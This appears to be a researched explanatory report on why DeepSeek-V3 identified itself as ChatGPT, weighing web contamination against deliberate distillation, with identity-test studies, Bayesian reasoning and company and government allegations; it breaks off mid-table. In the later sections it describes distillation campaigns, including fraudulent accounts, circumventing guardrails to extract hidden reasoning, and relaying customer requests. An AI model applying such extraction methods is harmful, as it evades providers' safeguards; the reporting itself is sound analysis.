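# DeepSeek-V3's claim to be ChatGPT and the dispute over distillation

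## What DeepSeek-V3 said in December 2024 and how it was explained

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. In late December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The model is called "open-weight" because anyone can download its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. The weights appeared online first, and the formal announcement followed on 26 December, according to AI Agent Index's *DeepSeek-V3*. Users who asked the model what it was soon noticed that it often answered "ChatGPT", the name of the chatbot run by the American company OpenAI.

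Some of them concluded that DeepSeek had trained V3 on ChatGPT's answers. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, describes it as a common technique that companies often use to make smaller models that run on phones. DeepSeek reported distilling the reasoning skills of its own R1 model into V3. The dispute is about distillation from a competitor, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. Rumours that DeepSeek had done this began with V3's release, Nolan writes, and by late January 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly investigating.

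### The model and its stated cost

Developers train a model like V3 in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on chosen examples, typically questions paired with good answers. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer as an assistant and can also teach it its own name.

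The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the computing time used to train V3. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) took 2.664 million hours of H800 graphics processor (GPU) time. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000 GPU hours. Everything after that, including fine-tuning, took 5,000 GPU hours, or under 0.2% of the total. DeepSeek multiplied the total, 2.788 million GPU hours, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get a cost of $5.576 million.

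The $5.576 million counts only processor time. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and trial runs, and it would also exclude any money DeepSeek might have spent on buying text from another company's model. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* compares using the figure as the full cost to treating one line of a bill of materials as the price of the product. SemiAnalysis puts the company's hardware spending over its history well above $500 million.

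DeepSeek-V3's design explains most of its savings in processor hours. The model had matched more expensive ones at a low cost, which raised the suspicion that DeepSeek had borrowed someone else's work. Simon Willison's blog note *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens and used 30.84 million processor hours, eleven times as many as V3. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, while V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion, about an eleventh of Llama's number. Training effort grows roughly with active parameters times tokens, so this difference accounts for most of the gap. Distillation could still have improved V3's answers, but the low training cost is poor evidence that it did.

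### What users saw

Willison was among the first to ask DeepSeek-V3 what model it was. On 25 December, before DeepSeek had published any description of the model, he reported in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that when he first asked "what model are you?", it answered that it was "based on OpenAI's GPT-4 architecture". GPT-4 was one of the models behind ChatGPT. He then asked "what deepseek model are you?" through the API, the paid interface that lets software send requests to a company's model. It replied that it was DeepSeek-V3 and that DeepSeek alone had created it. This question was an easier test than the first because it included the name DeepSeek.

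Two days later the AI researcher Lucas Beyer repeated the experiment. In a post that Neowin reproduced, he reported that V3 claimed to be ChatGPT in five of eight separate answers and DeepSeek-V3 in the other three.

V3 called itself ChatGPT in five of Beyer's eight answers, or 62.5%, but eight answers are too few to estimate its error rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 24.5% to 91.5%. If the true rate were 24.5%, five or more ChatGPT answers in eight would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 91.5%, five or fewer would be equally rare. The interval assumes that the eight answers were independent and came from the same question under the same settings. The sample does show that Willison's first answer was not a one-off, and that the same model could give either the right name or the wrong one in the same week.

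The account that spread furthest was Kyle Wiggers's (2024) TechCrunch article, *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT*. In TechCrunch's own tests, V3 also identified itself as ChatGPT. When asked how to use DeepSeek's API, it gave instructions for OpenAI's. It also told some of the same jokes as GPT-4, with the same punchlines.

The jokes are the weakest evidence here, because any model trained on web data could have picked them up. The API instructions look like stronger evidence, but *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) had described the same behaviour a month earlier in Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek. Spark appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and sent a user who wanted API details to an OpenAI page. People suspected that Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT. iFlytek denied this and blamed training data that many developers share,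 which includes OpenAI links. Li and colleagues use the term "identity confusion" for a model's false statement that it is another model or comes from another developer. They found it in about a quarter of the 27 models they tested.

The wording of the question continued to matter. After OpenAI's accusation in January 2025, two TechRadar editors asked DeepSeek which model it was, each in different words. One was told it was ChatGPT and the other that it was DeepSeek-V3, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT*. Researchers have since varied the wording systematically. *STEMMA* (2026), a framework for testing whether models identify themselves consistently, includes prompts with a cover story, such as a user who has forgotten which model this is and needs the right website to sort out a subscription. Nobody tested V3 this systematically in December 2024.

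### How a model comes to name its maker

A language model answers "what model are you?" by predicting text one token at a time, because it has no record of its origin to look up. It computes a probability for every possible next token, a program draws one of them, and the model repeats the computation with that token added to the text. After "I am", the candidates include "ChatGPT", "DeepSeek" and many other names. Their probabilities depend on what followed similar words in training.

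By 2024 the web was full of text about ChatGPT, including many conversations in which a chatbot, asked who it was, answered that it was ChatGPT and that OpenAI had trained it. When a base model trained on this text continues a conversation between a user and an AI assistant, it is likely to give the most famous assistant's name. Falcon, an older open model from Abu Dhabi, will answer that OpenAI built it on GPT-3. The language of the question also affects the answer. Li and colleagues list a report that Google's Gemini-Pro, asked in Chinese, claimed to be Wenxin, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu.

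The random draw at each step explains why Beyer got two different answers. If "ChatGPT" has a probability of about 60% at the decisive point, it will come up in most conversations but not all. Whichever name comes up then becomes part of the text the model continues. After "ChatGPT", the most likely continuation is something about GPT-4, and the answer to a later question about the API is more likely to describe OpenAI's. One early draw can therefore lead to many wrong details, which do not count as separate pieces of evidence.

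Developers normally correct this, and the correction takes little data. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its training data, fine-tuned its model OLMo 2 on roughly a million conversations. Its staff wrote 240 of them, about one in four thousand, to teach the model its identity. In these conversations, a user asks the assistant about itself, and the assistant gives its name and its maker.

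The other remedy is a system prompt, a text that the company places at the start of every conversation and that users usually don't see. If the prompt contains the model's name, the model only has to repeat it. DeepSeek was doing this by March 2025. In the model card for that month's update of V3, it gives the prompt from its website and app, a line of Chinese saying that the assistant is DeepSeek Chat, created by DeepSeek, followed by the date. DeepSeek had not done this with every model. In its usage notes for R1, which a Chinese programmers' forum reposted under the title *DeepSeek官方刚在X上分享了DeepSeek-R1最佳实践*, the company wrote that its website and app used no system prompt. If V3 also ran without one in December, it depended on fine-tuning alone for its name.

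Li and colleagues put most of the blame for identity confusion on this stage. They argue that a model cannot identify itself correctly unless its developers train it to, and that when this training is poor, it falls back on patterns from pre-training. On this account, V3 called itself ChatGPT both because the name appeared in its training text and because DeepSeek did too little to correct it afterwards. The lack of correction is a sign of haste or indifference at DeepSeek, but it does not show where the text came from.

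It also casts doubt on Beyer's remark that the split in his count gave "a rough idea" of part of DeepSeek's training data. The split reflects only the part of the data that shapes how the model answers questions about its identity. If 240 conversations in a million can determine what a model calls itself, a few hundred stray ChatGPT answers could plausibly disrupt that, and a few hundred lines of correction could hide a very large amount of ChatGPT text. How often V3 called itself ChatGPT is therefore almost no evidence of how much ChatGPT text it had learned from.

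### Three routes for ChatGPT's text

The first route is web contamination, the presence of AI-written text in data collected from the web. People paste ChatGPT's answers into forums, blogs and code repositories, and automated crawlers collect the pages. Developers often start building pre-training datasets with data from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has crawled the web since 2007. Each of its releases holds 200 to 400 tebibytes of text, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, which describes how one such dataset was made. Nobody can read that much text. A developer who uses recent web text without filtering it will therefore include ChatGPT's answers, even without intending to copy OpenAI or having any contact with its systems.

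The second source is public datasets of ChatGPT conversations, which researchers and hobbyists have collected and posted for fine-tuning since 2023. Falcon's developers, for example, fine-tuned its small chat version largely on Baize, a public set of dialogues that ChatGPT generated by talking to itself. Falcon's belief-like answer about OpenAI may therefore have come from this fine-tuning rather than from web contamination. A developer who uses such a dataset probably knows that they are training on ChatGPT's outputs, but someone else collected them.

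OpenAI objects most to the last route, in which a developer opens accounts, sends large numbers of questions through OpenAI's API, stores the answers and trains its own model on them. The developer has far more control than with the other two routes, because it can choose questions that target the skills its model lacks. Unlike the other two, this route also costs money and leaves records with OpenAI.

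All three routes can put the same sentence, in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT, into a model's training data. Contaminated web text enters mainly in pre-training, where it is a tiny part of trillions of tokens and where later fine-tuning should override it. Conversations from a public dataset or from the API would more likely enter in fine-tuning, where they directly teach the model how an assistant answers, so a small number left uncleaned could have a much larger effect. That makes the second and third routes somewhat better explanations for a false name that survives into the finished product. However, a developer secretly collecting API conversations on a large scale has every reason to delete each answer that contains "OpenAI" or "ChatGPT", and a simple text search would find them. The false name therefore fits careless distillation or an unfiltered web crawl better than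 it fits careful, secret distillation.

### Cook and Khlaaf

Wiggers put the question to two researchers, who agreed that ChatGPT's text had probably reached V3 but interpreted the evidence differently. Mike Cook, a research fellow at King's College London, thought the model had obviously been exposed to raw ChatGPT responses at some point, but that it was unclear where. He said it might have been an accident, but that developers had been known to train on other models' outputs on purpose, to benefit from what those models had learned. He thought the practice was bad for quality and compared it to photocopying a photocopy, with a little more lost each time. Any such loss is not obvious in V3, which performed about as well as the leading closed models of the day in DeepSeek's own tests.

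Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, was more inclined to suspect distillation. She accepted that the web was full of AI output, but she thought a model that had picked up ChatGPT's text by accident would not necessarily produce answers resembling the customised messages OpenAI gives its chatbot. Given how much money distillation can save a developer, she would not be surprised if DeepSeek had partly distilled OpenAI's models.

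They disagree about how much the form of the answer reveals. Khlaaf is right that most web text about ChatGPT refers to it in the third person, which would teach a model facts about ChatGPT but not the habit of speaking as ChatGPT. However, the chatbot's stock introductions are also among the things people paste most often, and a model that has learned to continue a dialogue needs only a modest number of them to pick up that habit. Her "not necessarily" allows for this. Choosing between the two readings would require knowing how many first-person ChatGPT answers were in V3's pre-training text and whose answers DeepSeek used for fine-tuning, and the screenshots show neither.

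## What DeepSeek disclosed and what tests of its outputs show

DeepSeek has not published V3's training text, but outsiders can examine the company's descriptions of it or compare V3's answers with those of other models. DeepSeek admits that V3's pre-training data contained answers from OpenAI's models. Its descriptions are incomplete on fine-tuning, the stage where such answers would most affect how a model identifies itself.

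### DeepSeek's account of its data

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024, DeepSeek wrote little about where the pre-training text came from. It reported that the data had more mathematics and code, more languages besides English and Chinese, and less repetition than the data for its previous model. It did not mention collecting AI-written text for pre-training or filtering it out.

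DeepSeek gave more detail about fine-tuning, which used 1.5 million examples. For mathematics, coding and logic puzzles, it started with answers from an internal version of R1, its reasoning model, which writes out long step-by-step working before it answers. These answers were accurate but long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek trained specialist models to combine R1's self-checking with a more concise style, and selected the best of their answers for V3. For everything else, such as creative writing, role-play and simple questions, an older DeepSeek model, V2.5, wrote the answers and human annotators checked them.

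If this account is complete, V3's only teachers in fine-tuning were DeepSeek's own models, and no ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI's API or public datasets went directly into that stage. The account leaves open what V2.5 was trained on. If DeepSeek had trained V2.5 on ChatGPT's answers, V2.5 could have passed their style and content on to V3 without any new requests to OpenAI. It could also have passed on the claim to be ChatGPT if the annotators missed a few answers containing it.

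DeepSeek also measured how much training on R1's answers improves another model. When it added them to V2.5's training, the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 74.6 to 83.2, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 31.1 to 37.4. Training on answers from DeepSeek's own R1 can therefore explain a good part of V3's strength in math and programming. The experiment did not cover general conversation, where users noticed the resemblance to ChatGPT.

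DeepSeek's admission about OpenAI's answers came in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of its paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The paper's supplement also describes the training data of V3-Base, the base model of V3, because DeepSeek built R1 on it. DeepSeek states that it used only ordinary web pages and e-books and no synthetic data, meaning text that a developer has a model write for training. But it adds that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. The January 2026 version of Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own edition of the paper, contains the same passage.

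The admission is plausible but is weak evidence against distillation, because a company accused of distillation would offer this explanation even if it were not the whole truth.

DeepSeek writes that it "did not intentionally include" synthetic data from OpenAI during the "cooldown", the final part of pre-training, when the developer makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the model's weights. Developers often save their best text for the cooldown, so it would be a natural place to add good ChatGPT answers. DeepSeek's broader statement about web pages and e-books covers the rest of pre-training. Neither statement covers fine-tuning, for which the December 2024 account is still the main disclosure.

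The R1 paper lists "self-cognition", apparently DeepSeek's term for questions about the model itself, among the subjects for which DeepSeek followed V3's methods and reused parts of V3's data when fine-tuning R1. This suggests that V3 had some training in its own identity, but that the training was too limited or too poor to work reliably.

DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this denial as convincing as anything a publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face and one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' replication attempts showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without OpenAI's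 examples.

That method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying this method to V3-Base with no fine-tuning beforehand. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

Tunstall's argument is a good reason to think that DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's reasoning examples to build R1. It applies less to V3, where the dispute is mostly about ordinary chat answers. It also doesn't rule out that R1 benefited indirectly from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base's pre-training data included a great deal of worked reasoning, and that this enabled the model to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. DeepSeek does not estimate how much of that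 reasoning OpenAI's models generated.

DeepSeek discloses one direct use of OpenAI's models. It sent test questions through OpenAI's API to compare V3 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time, and in two of the tests it used a version of GPT-4 to judge the answers. Developers do this routinely, so some traffic from DeepSeek to OpenAI would be unremarkable.

### Measuring distillation from the outside

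In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (January 2025), Lee, Zhou and colleagues tried to estimate from models' answers alone how much they had learned from other models. They measured how easily a model could be led to contradict its own identity and how closely its answers resembled GPT-4o's.

The identity measure started with 50 prompts on topics such as a model's team, technology and location. An automated tool then reworded the prompts over many rounds, keeping the versions that worked, to get past any identity training the model had received. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the answers with a list of facts. The "strict" score counts an answer only if the model falsely claims to be another known model or to come from another known developer. V3 scored 0.25, meaning about a quarter of the attempts succeeded. Because the tool searches for prompts that work,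 this is not the rate at which ordinary users would see the wrong name.

The scoring looks reliable. The researchers checked samples of V3's strict results by hand and agreed with the automated judge 96% of the time. However, some prompts may have suggested the wrong name, so Lee and colleagues also calculated a "hard" score, which counted only answers containing identity-related words absent from the prompt. V3's score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and R1's from 0.29 to 0.05. Much of the strict score may therefore reflect the models' tendency to repeat what a prompt suggests.

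To measure similarity, the researchers gave models questions from three collections covering general tasks, mathematics and everyday chatbot use. A language model compared each answer with GPT-4o's for style, logical structure and content, and rated the similarity from 1 to 5. V3 averaged 4.102. The table lists its results beside those of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Model | Strict identity score | Similarity to GPT-4o |
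|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 4.102 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.25 | 4.174 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 0.211 | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B, fine-tuned | 0.000 | 4.141 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.288 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned | 0.082 | 3.628 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that most well-known models, including V3, show a high degree of distillation, and that base models show more of it than fine-tuned ones. The second conclusion is hard to accept, because fine-tuning Llama would teach it to call itself Llama without removing most of what it had learned from a teacher model. Identity training is a much better explanation for the fall in Llama's score from 0.288 to 0.082 and in Qwen's from 0.211 to zero.

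Llama's base model also scored slightly higher than V3. If the identity score measured distillation, Meta would have distilled its rivals' models at least as heavily as DeepSeek did, before it began turning Llama into an assistant. Web contamination is a simpler explanation, and if it can produce a score of 0.288 in Llama, it can produce 0.25 in V3. Either weak identity training or ChatGPT conversations in the fine-tuning data could explain why V3 still scored like a base model after DeepSeek had fine-tuned it.

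DeepSeek also published the weights of V3-Base, so a researcher could test this directly by putting the same identity questions to both models, in a format that the base model can continue. If V3 named ChatGPT much more often than V3-Base did, fine-tuning must have strengthened the tendency, and the fine-tuning data would be suspect. If V3-Base named ChatGPT just as often, the web text would be enough to explain the behavior.

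### What similar answers show

The similarity scores avoid the problem of identity training, because a model can write like GPT-4o whatever it calls itself. To check that the measure responds to distillation, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the evaluation data and scored it after each of three passes. Between the first and third passes, its similarity score rose from 3.554 to 4.222 on the general questions and from 4.008 to 4.308 on the mathematics questions.

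This shows that imitation raises the score, but not that a high score implies imitation. The researchers trained and tested the model on the same data, so some of the rise may come from memorisation. A more useful comparison would have trained a second copy of the model for just as long on good answers from people or an unrelated model. If that copy's score had also risen, the measure would partly reflect answer quality. Capable models often solve a mathematics problem by the same steps, and most chatbots write in a similar style, with headings, lists and polite summaries.

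The scores also lie close together. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored only 4.240 against the later one, while Mistral-Large-2, from a French company, scored 3.898. V3 is between them, just above Microsoft's Phi-4 at 4.045. Microsoft has openly described using GPT-4 as a teacher for its Phi models, so on this measure V3 resembles GPT-4o about as much as a model known to have learned from OpenAI's. But so do Qwen and GLM-4-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and the measure does not show which of them also had an OpenAI model as a teacher.

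V3 looks less suspicious in a simpler comparison by Lee and colleagues, who also measured the overlap in two-word sequences between each model's answers and GPT-4o's. Phi-4 scored 0.277, Mistral-Large-2 0.244 and V3 0.220, not far above Llama's 0.213. Among the ten models from developers other than OpenAI, V3 ranks third in similarity as judged by the language model but sixth in shared word pairs. Its answers may follow GPT-4o's structure more closely than its wording. Distillation could produce this pattern, but one would also expect it from two strong models answering the same question.

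### How common a false identity is

Li and colleagues found identity confusion in 7 of the 27 models they tested, and compared the models' outputs to look for the cause. Output patterns tend to be more alike between versions of the same model than between different models. The confused models had their own distinct patterns, so the researchers concluded that these models were hallucinating (confidently stating something false) and were not copies of the models they claimed to be.

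This is good evidence against rebranding, which users had accused iFlytek of doing with Spark, but much weaker evidence against distillation. A student model trained on a few hundred thousand of a teacher model's answers still has its own architecture and pre-training, and its outputs can differ a great deal from the teacher's. Calling the error a "hallucination" also doesn't explain why the model produces one name and not another. The reason could be that the training data contained ChatGPT's answers, however they got there.

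Some of the cases Li and colleagues collected show that the name a model wrongly gives itself can be a poor guide to which model's outputs it was trained on. Google's Bard and Gemini-Pro both claimed in Chinese to come from Baidu, and Bard denied that Google had developed it. GPT-4 has introduced itself as GPT-3. The problem has also outlasted the early chatbots. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 41 commercial models named the wrong developer.

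### How far a false identity should change one's mind

DeepSeek may have deliberately trained V3 on answers it had collected from ChatGPT, or OpenAI's text may have reached V3 only through the web. V3's claim to be ChatGPT favours deliberate distillation only if the claim is more likely in the first case than in the second. By Bayes' rule, the odds of distillation after seeing the claim are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of these two likelihoods.

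The numbers below are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that deliberate distillation has a starting probability of 30%, and that a quarter of models with contaminated data but no deliberate distillation would call themselves ChatGPT.

| Chance of the false name if DeepSeek distilled | Likelihood ratio | Belief in distillation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 63% |
| 50% | 2 | 46% |
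| 25% | 1 | 30% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 15% |

Even if every distilled model called itself ChatGPT, DeepSeek-V3's use of the name would raise the estimated probability of distillation from 30% to only 63%. If distilled models used the name only as often as other models, the probability would stay at 30%.

The assumed rate of one in four is roughly what both surveys found, but it could easily be too high. The surveys counted any false identity, not only ChatGPT, and some of the models that misidentified themselves may have been distilled. If contamination alone led only one model in ten to claim to be ChatGPT, the ratio could be as high as 10 and the belief could reach 81%. Readers who think ordinary web text rarely has this effect therefore have reason to treat V3's answers as stronger evidence of distillation. The high scores of the Llama and Qwen base models count against that view, but they don't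 show how often the false claim survives fine-tuning, which is the rate that matters here.

The last row of the table represents a careful distiller who has deleted the teacher's name from the data. This makes the model less likely to give a false identity, so a false identity is evidence against this kind of distillation. It also means that a model that gives its correct name may still have been distilled. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B never gave a false identity, yet its answers were slightly closer to GPT-4o's than V3's were. That does not show that Alibaba distilled GPT-4o, but if Alibaba did, an identity test would not have detected it.

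A better test would look for traces that survive such a filter, including recurring phrases, similar ways of structuring answers and shared mistakes. Researchers would need to calibrate it on student models that were trained from the same base model and whose teachers were known, then try it on students they had not used to design it. Even a test that always identified the teacher correctly could not show whether the teacher's answers had reached the student through the web or through the API.

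## What companies and US authorities allege from account records

OpenAI's records could help settle how its text reached V3. A company that sells access to a model through an API can see which account sent each request, how the customer paid and what the model answered. These records are much better evidence of deliberate collection than V3's descriptions of itself. However, they don't show what happens to an answer after it leaves the company's servers. Investigators have to infer whether DeepSeek trained a model on it, and which model, from clues such as a prompt that makes sense only as a way of producing training data.

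Since January 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, a committee of the US House of Representatives and three US security agencies have accused DeepSeek of collecting the outputs of American models. The allegations have become more detailed over time, but most of the detail concerns models that DeepSeek made after V3, which it released in December 2024.

### The traffic of autumn 2024

The earliest reported activity took place in autumn 2024, before DeepSeek released V3 or R1. Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might have links to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the activity might have broken OpenAI's terms of service, or the group might have got around OpenAI's limits on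 how much data it could obtain. The two companies blocked the accounts, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*.

Text collected in the autumn could have reached both V3, which came out in late December, and R1, which came out in January. It could also have reached V3 by way of R1, because DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to prepare V3's mathematics and coding examples. But the reports do not give the amount of data, the OpenAI models that produced it or the subjects of the prompts. Those details would help distinguish collecting training data from testing, since DeepSeek acknowledges sending test questions to GPT-4o. A round of tests might take tens of thousands of requests, while collecting answers for fine-tuning would probably take hundreds of thousands, on a different mix of subjects. OpenAI should be able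 to tell the two apart from its logs.

The accusation became public in late January 2025, after R1's success wiped almost $1 trillion off American technology shares in a day. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models. Bloomberg noted that he did not describe the evidence.

OpenAI, whose records Sacks was presumably relying on, was more cautious than he was. It told the *Financial Times* that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, according to Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025), a summary of the newspaper's story. OpenAI declined to give further details (AIN, 2025). In its public statement, it said it was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". None of these statements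 mentioned V3, and the press connected them mainly with R1.

### *DeepSeek Unmasked*

OpenAI gave more detail to Congress. On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, published the report *DeepSeek Unmasked*. In its summary the committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful model distillation techniques" to create its model. It also found that DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China, that the chatbot manipulates its answers to suit Chinese propaganda, and that the company appears to use Nvidia chips that the US restricts from export.

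The committee reached its finding on distillation after meeting American industry leaders, who said they had "high confidence" in the allegation. It wrote that DeepSeek staff had used aliases, bought dozens of accounts and paid for them in ways that hid who they were. The heading above this account, however, refers only to "potential" unauthorized distillation.

The most specific evidence is a letter from OpenAI, which the House Select Committee on the CCP quotes at length. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around the protections in its models to extract "reasoning outputs", the working that OpenAI mostly hides from users. It also reported that they had used its models to grade other models' answers and to filter and transform training data, and that it had seen reasoning structures and turns of phrase in R1 that matched the behaviour of its own models.

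Training on the extracted reasoning would be the most direct kind of distillation. DeepSeek denied doing this for R1 in its reply to *Nature*'s referees. Both companies could be telling the truth, because OpenAI wrote that reasoning outputs "can be used" for distillation but did not say that DeepSeek trained R1 on them. DeepSeek's staff might have collected the outputs to study how OpenAI's models work, or to train something else.

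A model that grades answers decides which of them the student model learns from but does not write them. It can pass on OpenAI's standard of a good answer without any of OpenAI's text, so it could have improved V3 without giving it a reason to call itself ChatGPT. DeepSeek admits to a harmless form of this grading in its tests of V3. The letter goes further and describes filtering and transforming training data, which a test does not require. If "transform" includes rewriting, some of OpenAI's text would also have entered the data.

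The resemblance between R1's phrasing and that of OpenAI's models is weaker evidence, because R1 was built from V3-Base, whose training data, according to DeepSeek, included many answers from the web that OpenAI's models had generated.

Outsiders cannot check the letter, because the committee's footnote identifies it only as a document on file. The committee also does not describe any account records that its own staff examined. It relied on companies that compete with DeepSeek and stood to gain from restrictions on it. This is a reason to doubt the companies' interpretation more than their basic facts. Lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime, so OpenAI is unlikely to have invented the accounts. But a phrase such as "circumvented guardrails" could reflect a hostile reading of ambiguous logs.

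A year later, Mahmood (2026) testified before the same committee for the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, and said that independent reporting had corroborated its claims. The stories of January 2025, at least, do not independently corroborate them. Their information came from OpenAI and from people familiar with its investigation with Microsoft, so they mostly repeat the companies' account.

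### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reaching models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, and that distillation had continued and become more sophisticated despite its attempts to remove the users responsible.

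According to that story, OpenAI believed that DeepSeek wanted the outputs to train the next generation of R1. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, dates the activity to the year before the memo, which was after V3's release. The memo therefore supports the older allegation only indirectly, through the inference that if DeepSeek was willing to evade OpenAI's controls in 2025, it was probably willing to do so in 2024.

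John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, treated the older allegation as settled. He said Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". His committee had called the allegation only "highly likely", and the memo's reported contents do not justify his greater certainty.

### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* on 23 February 2026. It reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by three Chinese companies, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, about 1% of the total, compared with over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax.

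The content of the requests is better evidence of their purpose than their number. Some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it, step by step. Ordinary customers rarely need this, but a developer training a model to reason needs many examples of it. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. DeepSeek could use such grades in reinforcement learning for tasks like writing, where a program cannot check whether the answer is right. Claude also produced "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thought DeepSeek wanted in order to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

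Anthropic linked the accounts by shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. It then used data attached to the requests to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. If it did this correctly, its attribution is much firmer than Microsoft's reported belief that the people it saw might have links to DeepSeek.

Even 150,000 exchanges could affect a model. They would be a tiny part of a pre-training collection of trillions of tokens, but they equal a tenth of the 1.5 million examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3. However, Anthropic does not date these exchanges or name the DeepSeek model they helped train. They also came from Claude, so they cannot explain why V3 called itself ChatGPT.

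Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports far larger numbers for May to July 2026. It attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba in those months and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, or about 860,000 a day. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had found a way to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. It also alleges that DeepSeek secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, gave the customers Claude's answers and collected the exchanges for training. These customers were using coding tools, which can send many requests for a single task. Anthropic does not separate their requests from those that DeepSeek wrote itself, so 12.1 million is not a count of training examples.

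Relaying requests in this way could make a chatbot identify itself as another company's model without any distillation, because that company's model would be writing the answers. This is unlikely to explain what users saw in December 2024, because Anthropic's allegation concerns Claude and coding tools in 2026, and anyone can download V3's weights and question the model without going through DeepSeek's servers.

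Anthropic's totals include only what it detected and could attribute. The true totals may be higher, since Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, said American companies had had "mixed success" in detecting and preventing misuse. DeepSeek's gain is harder to determine. Anthropic reports that in its own research, fewer exchanges than these companies collected were enough to improve a model significantly. It has not shown that this happened at DeepSeek, and an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, points out that outsiders can hardly measure the benefit of a particular campaign. Anthropic also has an interest in the gain being seen as large, because it has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China and argued in its February report that distillation strengthens the case for them.

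### The joint advisory of September 2026

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The agencies named six Chinese companies and wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They stated outright that DeepSeek had done this to train R1 and V3. OpenAI's letter to the House committee had mentioned only R1.

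According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models for this purpose between late 2024 and mid-2025. The table lists them by release month. OpenAI has never released models called "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano", so the table gives the products the agencies probably meant.

| Public release | Models on the agencies' list |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o |
| July 2024 or April 2025 | "GPT-4 Mini" (GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini) |
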